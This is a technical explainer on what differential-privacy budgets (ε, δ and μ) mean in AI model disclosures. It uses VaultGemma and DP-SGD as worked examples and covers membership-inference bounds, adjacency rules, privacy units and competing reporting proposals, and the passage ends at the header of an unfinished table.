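# Single privacy-budget numbers in AI model disclosures: whether epsilon misleads non-expert readers and what to publish with it

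## What an epsilon value promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record in the underlying data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed it in 2006 for databases of personal information. Developers now also apply it to training AI models, where the output is the finished model. One number, epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the limit, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger limit.

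Developers who train a model this way usually publish ε as the measure of its protection. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and a second number, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name. Both numbers apply to sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A journalist or procurement officer who reads "ε ≤ 2.0" can tell that 1.0 would have been better and 3.0 worse, but not much else. They need the definition of ε to judge how strong the guarantee is and what it covers.

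### The inequality

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, and run the same randomized algorithm A on each. The algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and for every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

P stands for probability. The randomness comes only from the algorithm's choices, since the data stay fixed. In model training, A is the whole training procedure, and S could be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. The constant e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the output has the same distribution whatever the data, and the algorithm has learned nothing from them. At ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so no result can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the same limit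 applies to results that are more likely without the record.

The inequality describes a procedure, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), a primer for non-technical readers, illustrates this with a school that publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. The figure looks harmless, but if the school got it by taking the alphabetically first student's average, it has published that student's grades.

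Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, is a simple procedure that satisfies the definition. Damien Desfontaines explains it in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* with a survey on illegal drug use. Each participant flips a coin in secret. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. A drug user therefore answers "yes" with probability 75% (50% from truthful answers and 25% from the second flip), and a non-user answers "yes" with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

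The survey can still estimate the true rate, even though no single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. That leaves about 150 "yes" answers among the 500 honest ones, or 30%. The noise hides each person's true answer but averages out over many people, and DP training relies on the same effect.

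### From a ratio to a change of belief

A ratio of probabilities means little to most people. A change of belief is easier to picture. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data, and starts out believing with probability p that it was. After studying the output, the attacker updates. By Bayes' rule the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so the belief can reach at most

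e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p)

For an attacker who starts at 50%, this simplifies to e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 1.1 (two coins) | 3 | 75% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

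The factor that ε allows grows exponentially, so it is about 400 times as large at ε = 8 as at ε = 2, although ε itself is only four times as large. This is hard to see in the 50% column, the one explainers use most, because 88% and 99.97% both look high. It is clearer in the last column, where an attacker who begins with a 1% suspicion can get to 7% at ε = 2 and to near certainty at ε = 8. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the same ceiling in a form that explains the pattern, with the attacker's belief rising by at most ε on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

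The bound applies to any conclusion about a person, not only whether their record was included. Nissim and colleagues imagine Gertrude, 65, who has a $100,000 life insurance policy and is considering joining a medical study. Without her data, the study's results would lead her insurer to estimate her chance of dying within the year at 2% and charge her $2,000. If she joins and the researchers publish only results with ε = 0.01, the estimate can rise to at most 2.02%, and her premium by at most $20. With ε = 2, the estimate can rise to 13.1% and her premium to about $13,100. That is far less than the $50,000 or more she might pay if the insurer saw her test results, but the risk is not negligible, even though the results can be called "private" in both cases.

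All these figures are upper limits on what an attacker can learn when δ = 0, not forecasts of what one will learn. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) assumes an attacker who already has every record except the target's. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) goes further and allows for one who knows the training procedure and the model's parameters, and may even control the rest of the training data. Real attackers mostly have less to work with, which can greatly reduce their success. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) proves that for some algorithms with no finite ε, a more realistic attacker, who knows only a pool of candidates twice the size of the dataset, guesses membership correctly at most two times in three.

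There is dispute over how reassuring this is. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that intuitions from the coin-flip case are too pessimistic for complicated outputs. Her example is a randomized survey in which people choose among 3,790 emoji instead of "yes" and "no". At ε = ln 3, the published answer is wrong 99.92% of the time. For it to be true 75% of the time, as with the two coins, ε has to rise to about 9.3. The same ε can therefore allow very different amounts of actual exposure. But the example is less reassuring at ε = 9.3, where an observer who began with a 1 in 3,790 chance of guessing someone's emoji ends up right three times in four.

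Published rules of thumb reflect the same disagreement. The 2018 primer advises thinking of ε as a number between roughly 1/1000 and 1. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for machine learning practitioners, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and counts anything above 10 as a weak formal guarantee or none. The guide bases these tiers on what organizations have deployed and on how well attacks on trained models have worked. The belief formula can't justify the cutoff of 10, because at that value an attacker who starts at 50% could become up to 99.995% certain. Experts who met at a 2022 workshop were more critical of the deployments. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) reports that many large ones ended up with "little if any meaningful privacy".

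### Delta, the record and repeated use

Training methods for neural networks rarely satisfy the pure inequality. They satisfy a looser one with a small added allowance, delta:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Roughly speaking, δ is the probability that the ε limit fails. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, a post on the research community's site differentialprivacy.org, explains this using privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under one dataset than under the other. The loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. What happens when it does depends on the algorithm, and in the bad case the algorithm publishes somebody's record outright. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that exposed each record with probability δ would expose δn records on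 average. VaultGemma's δ is close to 1/n rather than far below it, since 13 trillion tokens cut into sequences of 1,024 make about 13 billion records. However, the bell-curve (Gaussian) noise used in model training does not fail catastrophically, and when the loss exceeds ε, it is usually by a little.

A δ above zero also changes the table of beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, showed that the guarantee can still be read in terms of an attacker's beliefs under this looser definition, but the ceilings are no longer absolute. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) treats them as bounds that hold with high probability but may fail. One training run also satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, and the developer picks one to publish. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, notes that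 a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8, and proposes a different number, μ, that summarizes the whole trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses.

The definition refers to "one record" but doesn't specify what a record is. The unit chosen as the record is called the privacy unit. In a hospital database with one row per patient, the unit is a person. In a text corpus, it can be a sentence, a document, everything one user wrote, or a fixed number of tokens. Ponomareva and colleagues note that protection for 32 tokens differs substantially from protection for 128 at the same ε and δ.

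Adjacency is the rule for how the two datasets may differ. Under add-or-remove, D′ has one record more or fewer. Under zero-out, the rule for VaultGemma, a blank replaces one record. These two rules give comparable guarantees. Under replace-one, any other record may replace the original, and the guarantee at equal ε is roughly twice as strong because a replacement can change the result more. For example, in a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, deleting one number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2.

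Privacy loss adds up when the same data is used again, which is called composition. If two computations have budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the limit for somebody who sees both outputs is ε₁ + ε₂, because the two probability ratios multiply and their exponents add. If a company trains two models on the same records at ε = 2 each, the combined budget is ε = 4, and the ceiling for an attacker who starts at 50% rises from 88% to 98%. The budgets do not add if the company trains the models on separate records.

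The same arithmetic applies when one person, or one text, accounts for several records. The guarantee for the whole group of records, called group privacy, weakens quickly as the group grows. For k records, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by k·e^(kε). Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user contributes up to 20 examples and the guarantee for a single example is ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴. For the user as a whole, ε is 40 and δ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A factor of e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷, so the guarantee puts practically no limit on belief.

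### How training produces the number

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi and colleagues adapted it to deep learning in 2016, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out essentially the same recipe ten years later. Ordinary training repeats one move many thousands of times. The software takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's parameters to fit that example better) and shifts the parameters a little according to the average. DP-SGD alters that move so that no example can leave a clear mark:

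1. Sample a batch. Each record enters at random, with the same small probability.
2. Cap each record's gradient. The software measures the length of every gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
3. Add noise. The software sums the capped gradients and adds a random number from a bell curve to every coordinate. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
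4. Update. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and moves the parameters accordingly.

Without the cap, an unusual record could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. VaultGemma, for example, was trained for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of about 0.6 times the largest contribution a single sequence can make. That is small enough, compared with the sum of half a million contributions, for the model to learn.

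The noise is also not very large compared with the push from one sequence. If an attacker could see a single update and knew everything about it except whether one particular sequence had contributed, they could guess correctly up to about 79% of the time. Sampling lowers the risk because a given sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch, and the attacker does not know which batches it entered. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling.

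The privacy risk from each step is tiny, but it accumulates over the 100,000 steps through composition. Software called a privacy accountant computes the total ε from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and a chosen δ. It doesn't need the cap C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. A larger noise multiplier lowers ε, while a higher sampling rate or more steps raise it.

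Accounting methods differ in how tightly they bound the total. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run with σ = 4, a 1% sampling rate, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem then available yields ε ≈ 9.34, while their moments accountant, which uses the known shape of the noise, yields ε ≈ 1.26. For the same trained model, the ceiling on belief falls from 99.99% to 78%. Careful reports give "ε ≤ 2.0" rather than "ε = 2.0" because the figure is the smallest bound that could be proved with the method used, and the true value may be lower.

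Once training ends, the guarantee cannot weaken unless someone uses the training data again. People can probe the weights, combine them with outside information or fine-tune them on other data, and the bound for the original records does not change. This is important for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot control what people try. A defense that works only against today's attacks offers no guarantee against later ones.

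### Outside the promise

DP compares an algorithm's output with and without a given record, and ε limits only the difference. It does not limit what people could learn either way. Nissim and colleagues give the example of John, who drinks several glasses of red wine with dinner. A study links red wine to a higher risk of a certain cancer, and a friend who knows John's habits concludes that he is at risk. The friend would have concluded the same if John had not taken part. In another of their examples, an acquaintance estimates a teacher's salary from the district's published averages. Either disclosure could hurt the person concerned, but neither counts as a failure of DP, whatever the ε, because a standard that ruled them out would also prevent studies from publishing any finding that applied to anyone.

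A language model makes such inferences at scale, applying general patterns from its training data to whoever comes up in conversation, including people who appear nowhere in that data. A low ε does not prevent this, and Ponomareva and colleagues state that DP addresses only the anonymization of data. A low ε also does not show whether people consented to the use of their text or whether the developer collected more of it than necessary.

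The other large gap is that the ε in a model's documentation covers the records in its training set but not what users type into the finished product. If somebody pastes a medical letter into a chatbot, training the model at ε = 2 does nothing to protect that letter. What happens to it depends on who operates the service and what they log. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and argues that researchers focus too much on the memorization of training data, compared with risks such as data collection and leaks while a model is in use.

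Prompts can also have a DP guarantee, but it requires a different technique, one that alters the text before it leaves the user's device or employer. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, found that a good part of the research on protecting prompts uses this approach, but none of the 11 publicly available tools they examined did. If an operator later trains a new model on its users' conversations, those conversations become training records for the new model, and the old model's ε does not cover them.

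## Why two epsilon values often cannot be compared

Google published VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2.0 together with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If Google had chosen a larger δ, the same calculation for the same model would have given a smaller ε. So when two models have different epsilons, one may protect its training data better, or their developers may simply have chosen different deltas or adjacency rules.

### One training run, many pairs

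Each ε has a smallest δ at which a training run still satisfies the DP inequality, and that δ shrinks as ε grows. Researchers call this curve the privacy profile, and a published (ε, δ) pair is one point on it.

The curve has an exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise to a result:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. μ is the most that one record can change the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At μ = 1, one record can shift the result by up to one standard deviation of the noise. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates this mechanism's ε at several deltas: 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 4.9 at 10⁻⁶, 5.3 at 10⁻⁷ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸. The noise and the data are the same at every δ, including δ = 0.38, where ε could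 be reported as 0.

There is no standard value of δ. Developers often set it based on the size of the dataset, so models trained on different amounts of data tend to have different values of δ. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a standard, an organization can also choose the δ that makes its ε look small.

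A difference in δ explains the reversed ranking mentioned earlier, in which a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 is less private than one with ε = 8. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first mechanism has δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ = 1.31, and the second has δ = 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to μ = 1.26. The second therefore adds slightly more noise relative to what one record can contribute. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε would be about 5.7. The difference in protection is small, but a reader who compared only the epsilons would think the first mechanism was more private, and by a factor of 7.4 if they compared values of e^ε.

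### How a single pair can exaggerate the risk

A lone pair can also make a model look much less private than it is. Gomez and colleagues take an image classifier that De and colleagues trained in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attacker examines the finished model and has to decide whether a certain picture was in the training data. They can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when they wrongly conclude that the picture was there, and a miss, when they wrongly conclude that it was not. If the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of α, an (ε, δ) pair guarantees that they will miss at least this share of the pictures that were in the data:

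max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^−ε (1 − δ − α)}

With ε = 8 and α = 10%, the middle term is far below zero and the last is about 0.0003, so the pair allows the attacker to identify as many as 99.97% of the pictures. The paper prints 99.95%, which doesn't match its own formula. The privacy accountant's full curve for the same run gives a limit of 61%. The gap is wider for a more careful attacker with a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the pair still allows 99.97% but the true limit is about 22%.

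An (epsilon, delta) pair can be correct, but many different algorithms satisfy the same pair, including randomized response that gives the true answer 99.97% of the time. A reader who has only the pair can't tell whether the model leaks information like randomized response or like DP-SGD, which spreads its leakage over thousands of noisy steps.

The same problem limits attempts to translate an (ε, δ) pair into plain statements about belief. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* does this for guarantees with δ above zero. In its example, employees answer whether they feel supported by their manager, who receives a noisy count with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The manager starts out 50% sure that a certain employee will answer "no". If δ were zero, the manager's belief after seeing the count would always be between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the paper's theorem guarantees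 that range with probability at least 99%. This is much weaker than the one-in-ten-million failure rate a reader might expect from δ, because a mechanism can satisfy the pair and still exceed the ε limit with probability greater than δ.

The paper also shows that an attacker who starts below 50% can gain more than one who starts at 50%. With δ = 0, the largest possible rise in belief is (e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1), for an attacker who starts at 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 2, that attacker goes from 27% to 73%, a rise of 46 points, compared with 38 points for one who starts at 50%. At ε = 8, the largest rise is from 1.8% to 98.2%. Percentages like these are easier to understand than ε, but they are calculated from the published (ε, δ) pair, so they cannot restore the information lost when the developer reduced the curve to one point.

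### The trade-off curve and μ

The complete description of what an attacker can do is the trade-off curve. For each false-alarm rate α, it gives the lowest miss rate that any attack can reach:

f(α) = the smallest miss rate among all attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most α

If the model reveals nothing about the record, an attacker can only guess at random, and f(α) = 1 − α. The curve gets lower as the model leaks more. The curve contains the same information as the privacy profile, and software can convert one into the other.

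Publishing a whole curve is awkward, so Gomez and colleagues propose to summarize it with one number from Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP). A run satisfies μ-GDP if its trade-off curve is nowhere below this one:

f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

The formula describes a simple guessing game. The attacker sees a single number. If the record was not in the training data, the number comes from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the record was in the data, the bell curve is centered on μ. An attacker who accepts 10% false alarms concludes "in" whenever the number is above 1.28, because a draw from the curve centered on 0 exceeds that value 10% of the time. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, μ is 1.57, and a draw from the curve centered on 1.57 exceeds 1.28 about 61% of the time. (A table in the same paper lists this run at μ = 1.3, but the run's noise and sampling settings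 agree with 1.57.)

The table below lists the epsilons and attack ceilings for different values of μ. The epsilons come from Kulynych and Honkela, and the attack ceilings come from Gomez and colleagues.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ | Most records caught at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.14% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 0.23% | 1.9% | 15% |
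| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.48% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

Some of the same researchers proved in 2025 that the ceilings in the last three columns also apply to attempts to single a person out, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record. For those attacks, the percentage at the top of the column is the attacker's chance of success without the model. At μ = 1, someone with a 1% chance of guessing a detail without the model can reach at most 9.2% with it.

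Budgets are also easy to combine on this scale. If two releases from the same data have μ₁ and μ₂, their combined μ is √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two models with μ = 1 each have a combined μ of 1.41, or an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding their separate epsilons would give 8.8.

### Computing μ and checking the fit

Gomez and colleagues' procedure has three steps. The developer computes the run's trade-off curve with a privacy accountant, then finds the smallest μ whose curve is nowhere above it. The result is always a valid guarantee, but it may be a loose one, so the optional last step measures how much the summary exaggerates the risk. The measure is called regret. It is the smallest κ for which

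f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_μ(α) at every α

The regret, κ, is how far the run's true curve has to move both left and down before no part of it is above the μ curve. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage (the share of records caught minus the false-alarm rate) by at most two percentage points, and Gomez and colleagues would treat μ as a practically complete description of the guarantee. For the CIFAR-10 run, regret is 0.001 with μ and 0.217 with the usual (ε, δ) pair. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

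The 0.01 threshold is absolute, so it is lenient where attacks are most worrying. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain works at very low false-alarm rates, where the ceiling is tiny. At μ = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the ceiling is 0.33%, so an error of one percentage point would be about three times the ceiling. Gomez and colleagues plotted their image models on a logarithmic scale and found that μ followed the true curves closely at low false-alarm rates too. A developer with a different kind of run would have to repeat that check.

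### Where μ does not work

Some algorithms have no finite μ. Under μ-GDP, an attacker who raises no false alarms must miss every record, so no value of μ covers an algorithm that exposes a record outright with probability δ. Nobody can work out μ from a single (ε, δ) pair alone if δ is above zero. For such algorithms, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the whole curve, next to the usual ε.

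μ can also mislead when it exists but fits badly. Terada and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, at the same variance. Reported as pairs, the Laplace mechanism looks much better, with ε = 1 and δ = 0 against ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the Gaussian one. Reported as μ, it looks worse, at 1.03 against 0.71. In fact, the answer depends on the attacker. At 1% false alarms, an attacker can catch 2.7% of records under Laplace noise and 5.3% under Gaussian noise. At 25% false alarms, the figures are 63% and 51%. The two trade-off curves cross, so neither mechanism is more private overall, and any single number that ranks them will be wrong for some attackers. Gomez and colleagues write that values of μ are directly comparable across any mechanisms, which is too strong. A smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee, but the mechanism with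 the larger μ may still leak less in practice if its μ is a loose fit.

The paper's rule of thumb for DP-SGD is that regret stays below 0.01 if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. The CIFAR-10 run used a multiplier of 9.4. VaultGemma trained for far more steps than the rule requires, but its multiplier was only 0.614, so the rule doesn't establish that μ fits.

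A rough calculation suggests that μ may fit VaultGemma badly. If the model's published (ε, δ) pair came from a plain Gaussian mechanism, μ would be about 0.33. A standard approximation for long DP-SGD runs is μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), where q is the sampling rate, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. It gives 1.56 for the CIFAR-10 run, almost the same as the exact calculation, but about 0.05 for VaultGemma. The gap probably arises because each sequence entered only about four batches, and with so little noise, one unlucky draw could reveal much more than usual. An ε of 2.0 at such a small δ mostly reflects those rare draws, so it may greatly overstate typical leakage. Neither 0.33 nor 0.05 is a guarantee, and a valid μ could be higher than both because it must also cover the rare draws. Google could settle the question with its own privacy accountant, but the *VaultGemma* report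 gives neither μ nor a privacy curve.

### Removing a record or replacing it

Two epsilons at the same δ can mean different things if the developers used different adjacency rules. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) notes that researchers often gloss over this choice. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee for adding or removing a record also implies a weaker one for replacing it, with ε becoming 2ε and δ becoming (1 + e^ε)δ. The same conversion applies to VaultGemma's zero-out rule, because a replacement is two zero-out steps. Its ε ≤ 2.0 therefore guarantees ε ≤ 4.0 at δ ≤ 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the adversary may swap one sequence for another. These are upper limits, and a privacy accounting method designed for replacement would usually give smaller ones.

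The appropriate rule depends on what the attacker already knows. Adding or removing a record fits an attacker who wants to learn whether a text was in the training data. Replacing a record fits one who knows that some version of the text was there and wants to learn what it said. For example, suppose a Gaussian mechanism has μ = 1 under add-or-remove. An attacker who initially thinks a record is 50% likely to have been included can guess correctly at most 69% of the time. Under the same mechanism, an attacker who knows the record was included and must choose between two equally likely versions of it can be right up to 84% of the time.

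Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether leakage in real training can exceed the ε for add-or-remove. They built pairs of datasets that differed in one record, and chose the two versions of that record to push the model as hard as possible in opposite directions. Using 25,000 runs for each estimate, they measured leakage above the ε for add-or-remove and close to the ε for replacement. This did not break the add-or-remove guarantee, because its ε does not cover attacks that tell two versions of a record apart. But common software libraries calculate ε for add-or-remove by default, so a developer who wants to hide a label or an attribute may overestimate the protection.

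Their results for more realistic attackers were mixed. When they fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures, an attacker who could only insert one altered picture into the data could still exceed the add-or-remove figure if each record had a high chance of entering a batch. The attack grew weaker as that chance fell, and it stayed below the add-or-remove figure when they trained a small network from scratch. VaultGemma was also trained from scratch, and each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a batch. The results therefore give little reason to expect that a real attacker could exploit the difference in VaultGemma, although nobody has run this test on a model of its size.

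The way a developer draws batches also affects the comparison. According to *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024), including each record independently at random behaves much like add-or-remove, while drawing batches of a fixed size behaves like replacement. In a fixed-size batch, leaving one record out lets another in. VaultGemma used a version of independent sampling that pads small batches and cuts large ones to a fixed size. Anyone comparing its epsilon with another model's should check how the other model's batches were drawn.

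### Which number to publish

Gomez and colleagues argue that a good measure should be short, rank mechanisms correctly and describe common algorithms accurately. They find that only μ meets all three criteria for DP-SGD. Cyffers does not object to using μ for internal accounting, but she disagrees that a new measure is needed. She wants developers to convert the final result into an (ε, δ) pair, because every variant of DP can be converted to this form and most existing results use it. She thinks a slightly loose conversion does no harm because readers should look only at the order of magnitude of ε. She also notes that no single number can rank all mechanisms, and the comparison of Laplace and Gaussian noise supports this.

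Reading ε by order of magnitude avoids much of the problem with δ, but it is too coarse for the range in which developers publish. At μ = 1, changing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ only moves ε from 4.4 to 5.8. The small error in Cyffers's own conversion formula, ε = μ√(2 ln(1/δ)), doesn't matter at this scale either. For μ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 9.6 instead of the exact 10. However, at δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian mechanisms with ε = 1 and ε = 8 have μ = 0.27 and μ = 1.67. An attacker who accepts 1% false alarms can detect about 2% of records in the first case and 26% in the second, a thirteenfold difference that a reader would miss by treating both epsilons as "single digits".

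A loose conversion to ε can affect public debate, as it did with the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, and critics questioned whether such a large value protected anyone. Terada and colleagues traced the figure to the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. In its budget document, the Bureau combined the two budgets before converting them and got 17.44. Both figures are for δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and under either one an attacker could succeed almost every time. The original guarantee, before conversion, is much stronger and limits an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate to catching 70% of records.

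Terada and colleagues propose a way to keep the familiar scale without this loss. They take the true ceiling g on the share of records caught at a stated false-alarm rate α, and look up which ε with δ = 0 would give the same ceiling:

ε_α = max{ln(g/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − g))}

For the census, this gives 4.25 at 1% false alarms, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8, it gives about 3.1 at 1% and 1.8 at 10%. Unlike μ, these figures are on the same scale as the epsilons in existing guidelines. However, they depend on the false-alarm rate α, just as the usual ε depends on δ, so Terada and colleagues suggest publishing the range over a stated interval, such as 2.93 to 4.25 for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. Each value also describes only one kind of attacker. The census data do not satisfy differential privacy with ε = 4.25, but a journalist who saw that number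 without its α could easily think they did.

μ lacks established guidelines, which is a practical weakness. Kulynych and Honkela try to supply them by matching attack success under μ-GDP to attack success under an ε with δ = 0. They recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious conversion and μ ≈ ε/3 where very unlikely events can be ignored. Under the cautious conversion, an organization that wants the protection of ε = 1 would set μ at 0.2. The rule is meant for choosing a budget, and using it to interpret a published ε would be a mistake. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 0.5, but dividing ε by 5 gives 0.4, which overstates the mechanism's privacy protection.

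For comparing two DP-SGD runs, μ is the better number if the fit is good and both developers used the same adjacency rule. It removes the choice of δ and directly gives upper limits on attack success. The case for keeping (ε, δ) is strongest where the fit is poor or the only known guarantee is a single pair. Publishing both would take a developer almost no extra work, since the same accountant produces them. Whether μ would help a non-expert is less clear. Gomez and colleagues recommend it mainly for regulators and researchers, and a newspaper reader is no more likely to understand "μ = 0.5" than "ε = 2".

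Neither ε nor μ specifies the privacy unit or the adjacency rule. Cyffers argues that assumptions about which datasets count as adjacent and what counts as the algorithm's output deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

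## The unit of privacy, repeated text and leakage tests

VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2.0 limits the influence of one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. Text by or about one person may fill part of a sequence or hundreds of sequences. How well the model protects a text therefore depends on how Google divided its training data into sequences and how often the text appears there.

### How Google built the sequences

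Google trained VaultGemma from scratch on the same data as Gemma 2, a model family without DP. Most of the data is English text from web documents, code and science articles. The guarantee applies to the sequences produced by two preparatory steps, which *VaultGemma* calls sampling and packing.

In the sampling step, Google weighted each source by quality and drew documents from highly weighted sources more often. One document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. In the packing step, the software filled sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens, splitting long documents across several sequences and combining short ones. If a repeated document produced repeated sequences, each counted as a separate privacy unit.

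Packing alone can change the guarantee for a document. A 3,000-token article usually spans four sequences, so by the group-privacy rule the guarantee for the whole article is ε = 8. If the software drew the article seven times, it would span about 28 sequences, with ε = 56. A short email normally fits inside one sequence, so ε = 2 covers all of it.

The published ε accounts for training on one sequence repeatedly, but not for a second copy of that sequence elsewhere in the data.

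Google chose the length of 1,024 tokens mainly to save computing power. DP training works best with very large batches, and shorter sequences made these practical on the 2,048 chips Google used. The choice was not based on how much text about a person needs protection. If Google had trained at ε = 2 with sequences twice as long, the same ε would have covered twice as much text.

### Seven copies of one text

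The guarantee for a text that occurs seven times follows from applying the DP inequality seven times. Let P₀ be the probability that a model trained without any of the copies does some particular thing, such as completing a sentence with a certain phone number. Let P₁ be the probability with one copy in the data, P₂ with two copies, and so on. If each copy fits within one sequence, then

P₁ ≤ e² × P₀ + δ

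P₂ ≤ e² × P₁ + δ ≤ e⁴ × P₀ + (1 + e²) × δ

and after seven steps

P₇ ≤ e¹⁴ × P₀ + (1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e¹²) × δ

So ε rises from 2 to 14, and the factor e^ε from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The terms in the last bracket add up to about 188,000, which raises δ from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. (The simpler multiplier given earlier, k·e^(kε), is looser and would put δ at about 9 × 10⁻⁴.)

At ε = 14, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the text was in the data could end up 55% sure, so the bound gives almost no protection against membership inference. It still limits how likely the model is to reproduce a long secret. Suppose the text contains a random ten-digit number, which a model that had never seen it would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing. The table shows how the limit weakens as the data contains more copies of the text.

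| Copies | ε | δ | Highest chance that the model produces the number |
|---|---|---|---|
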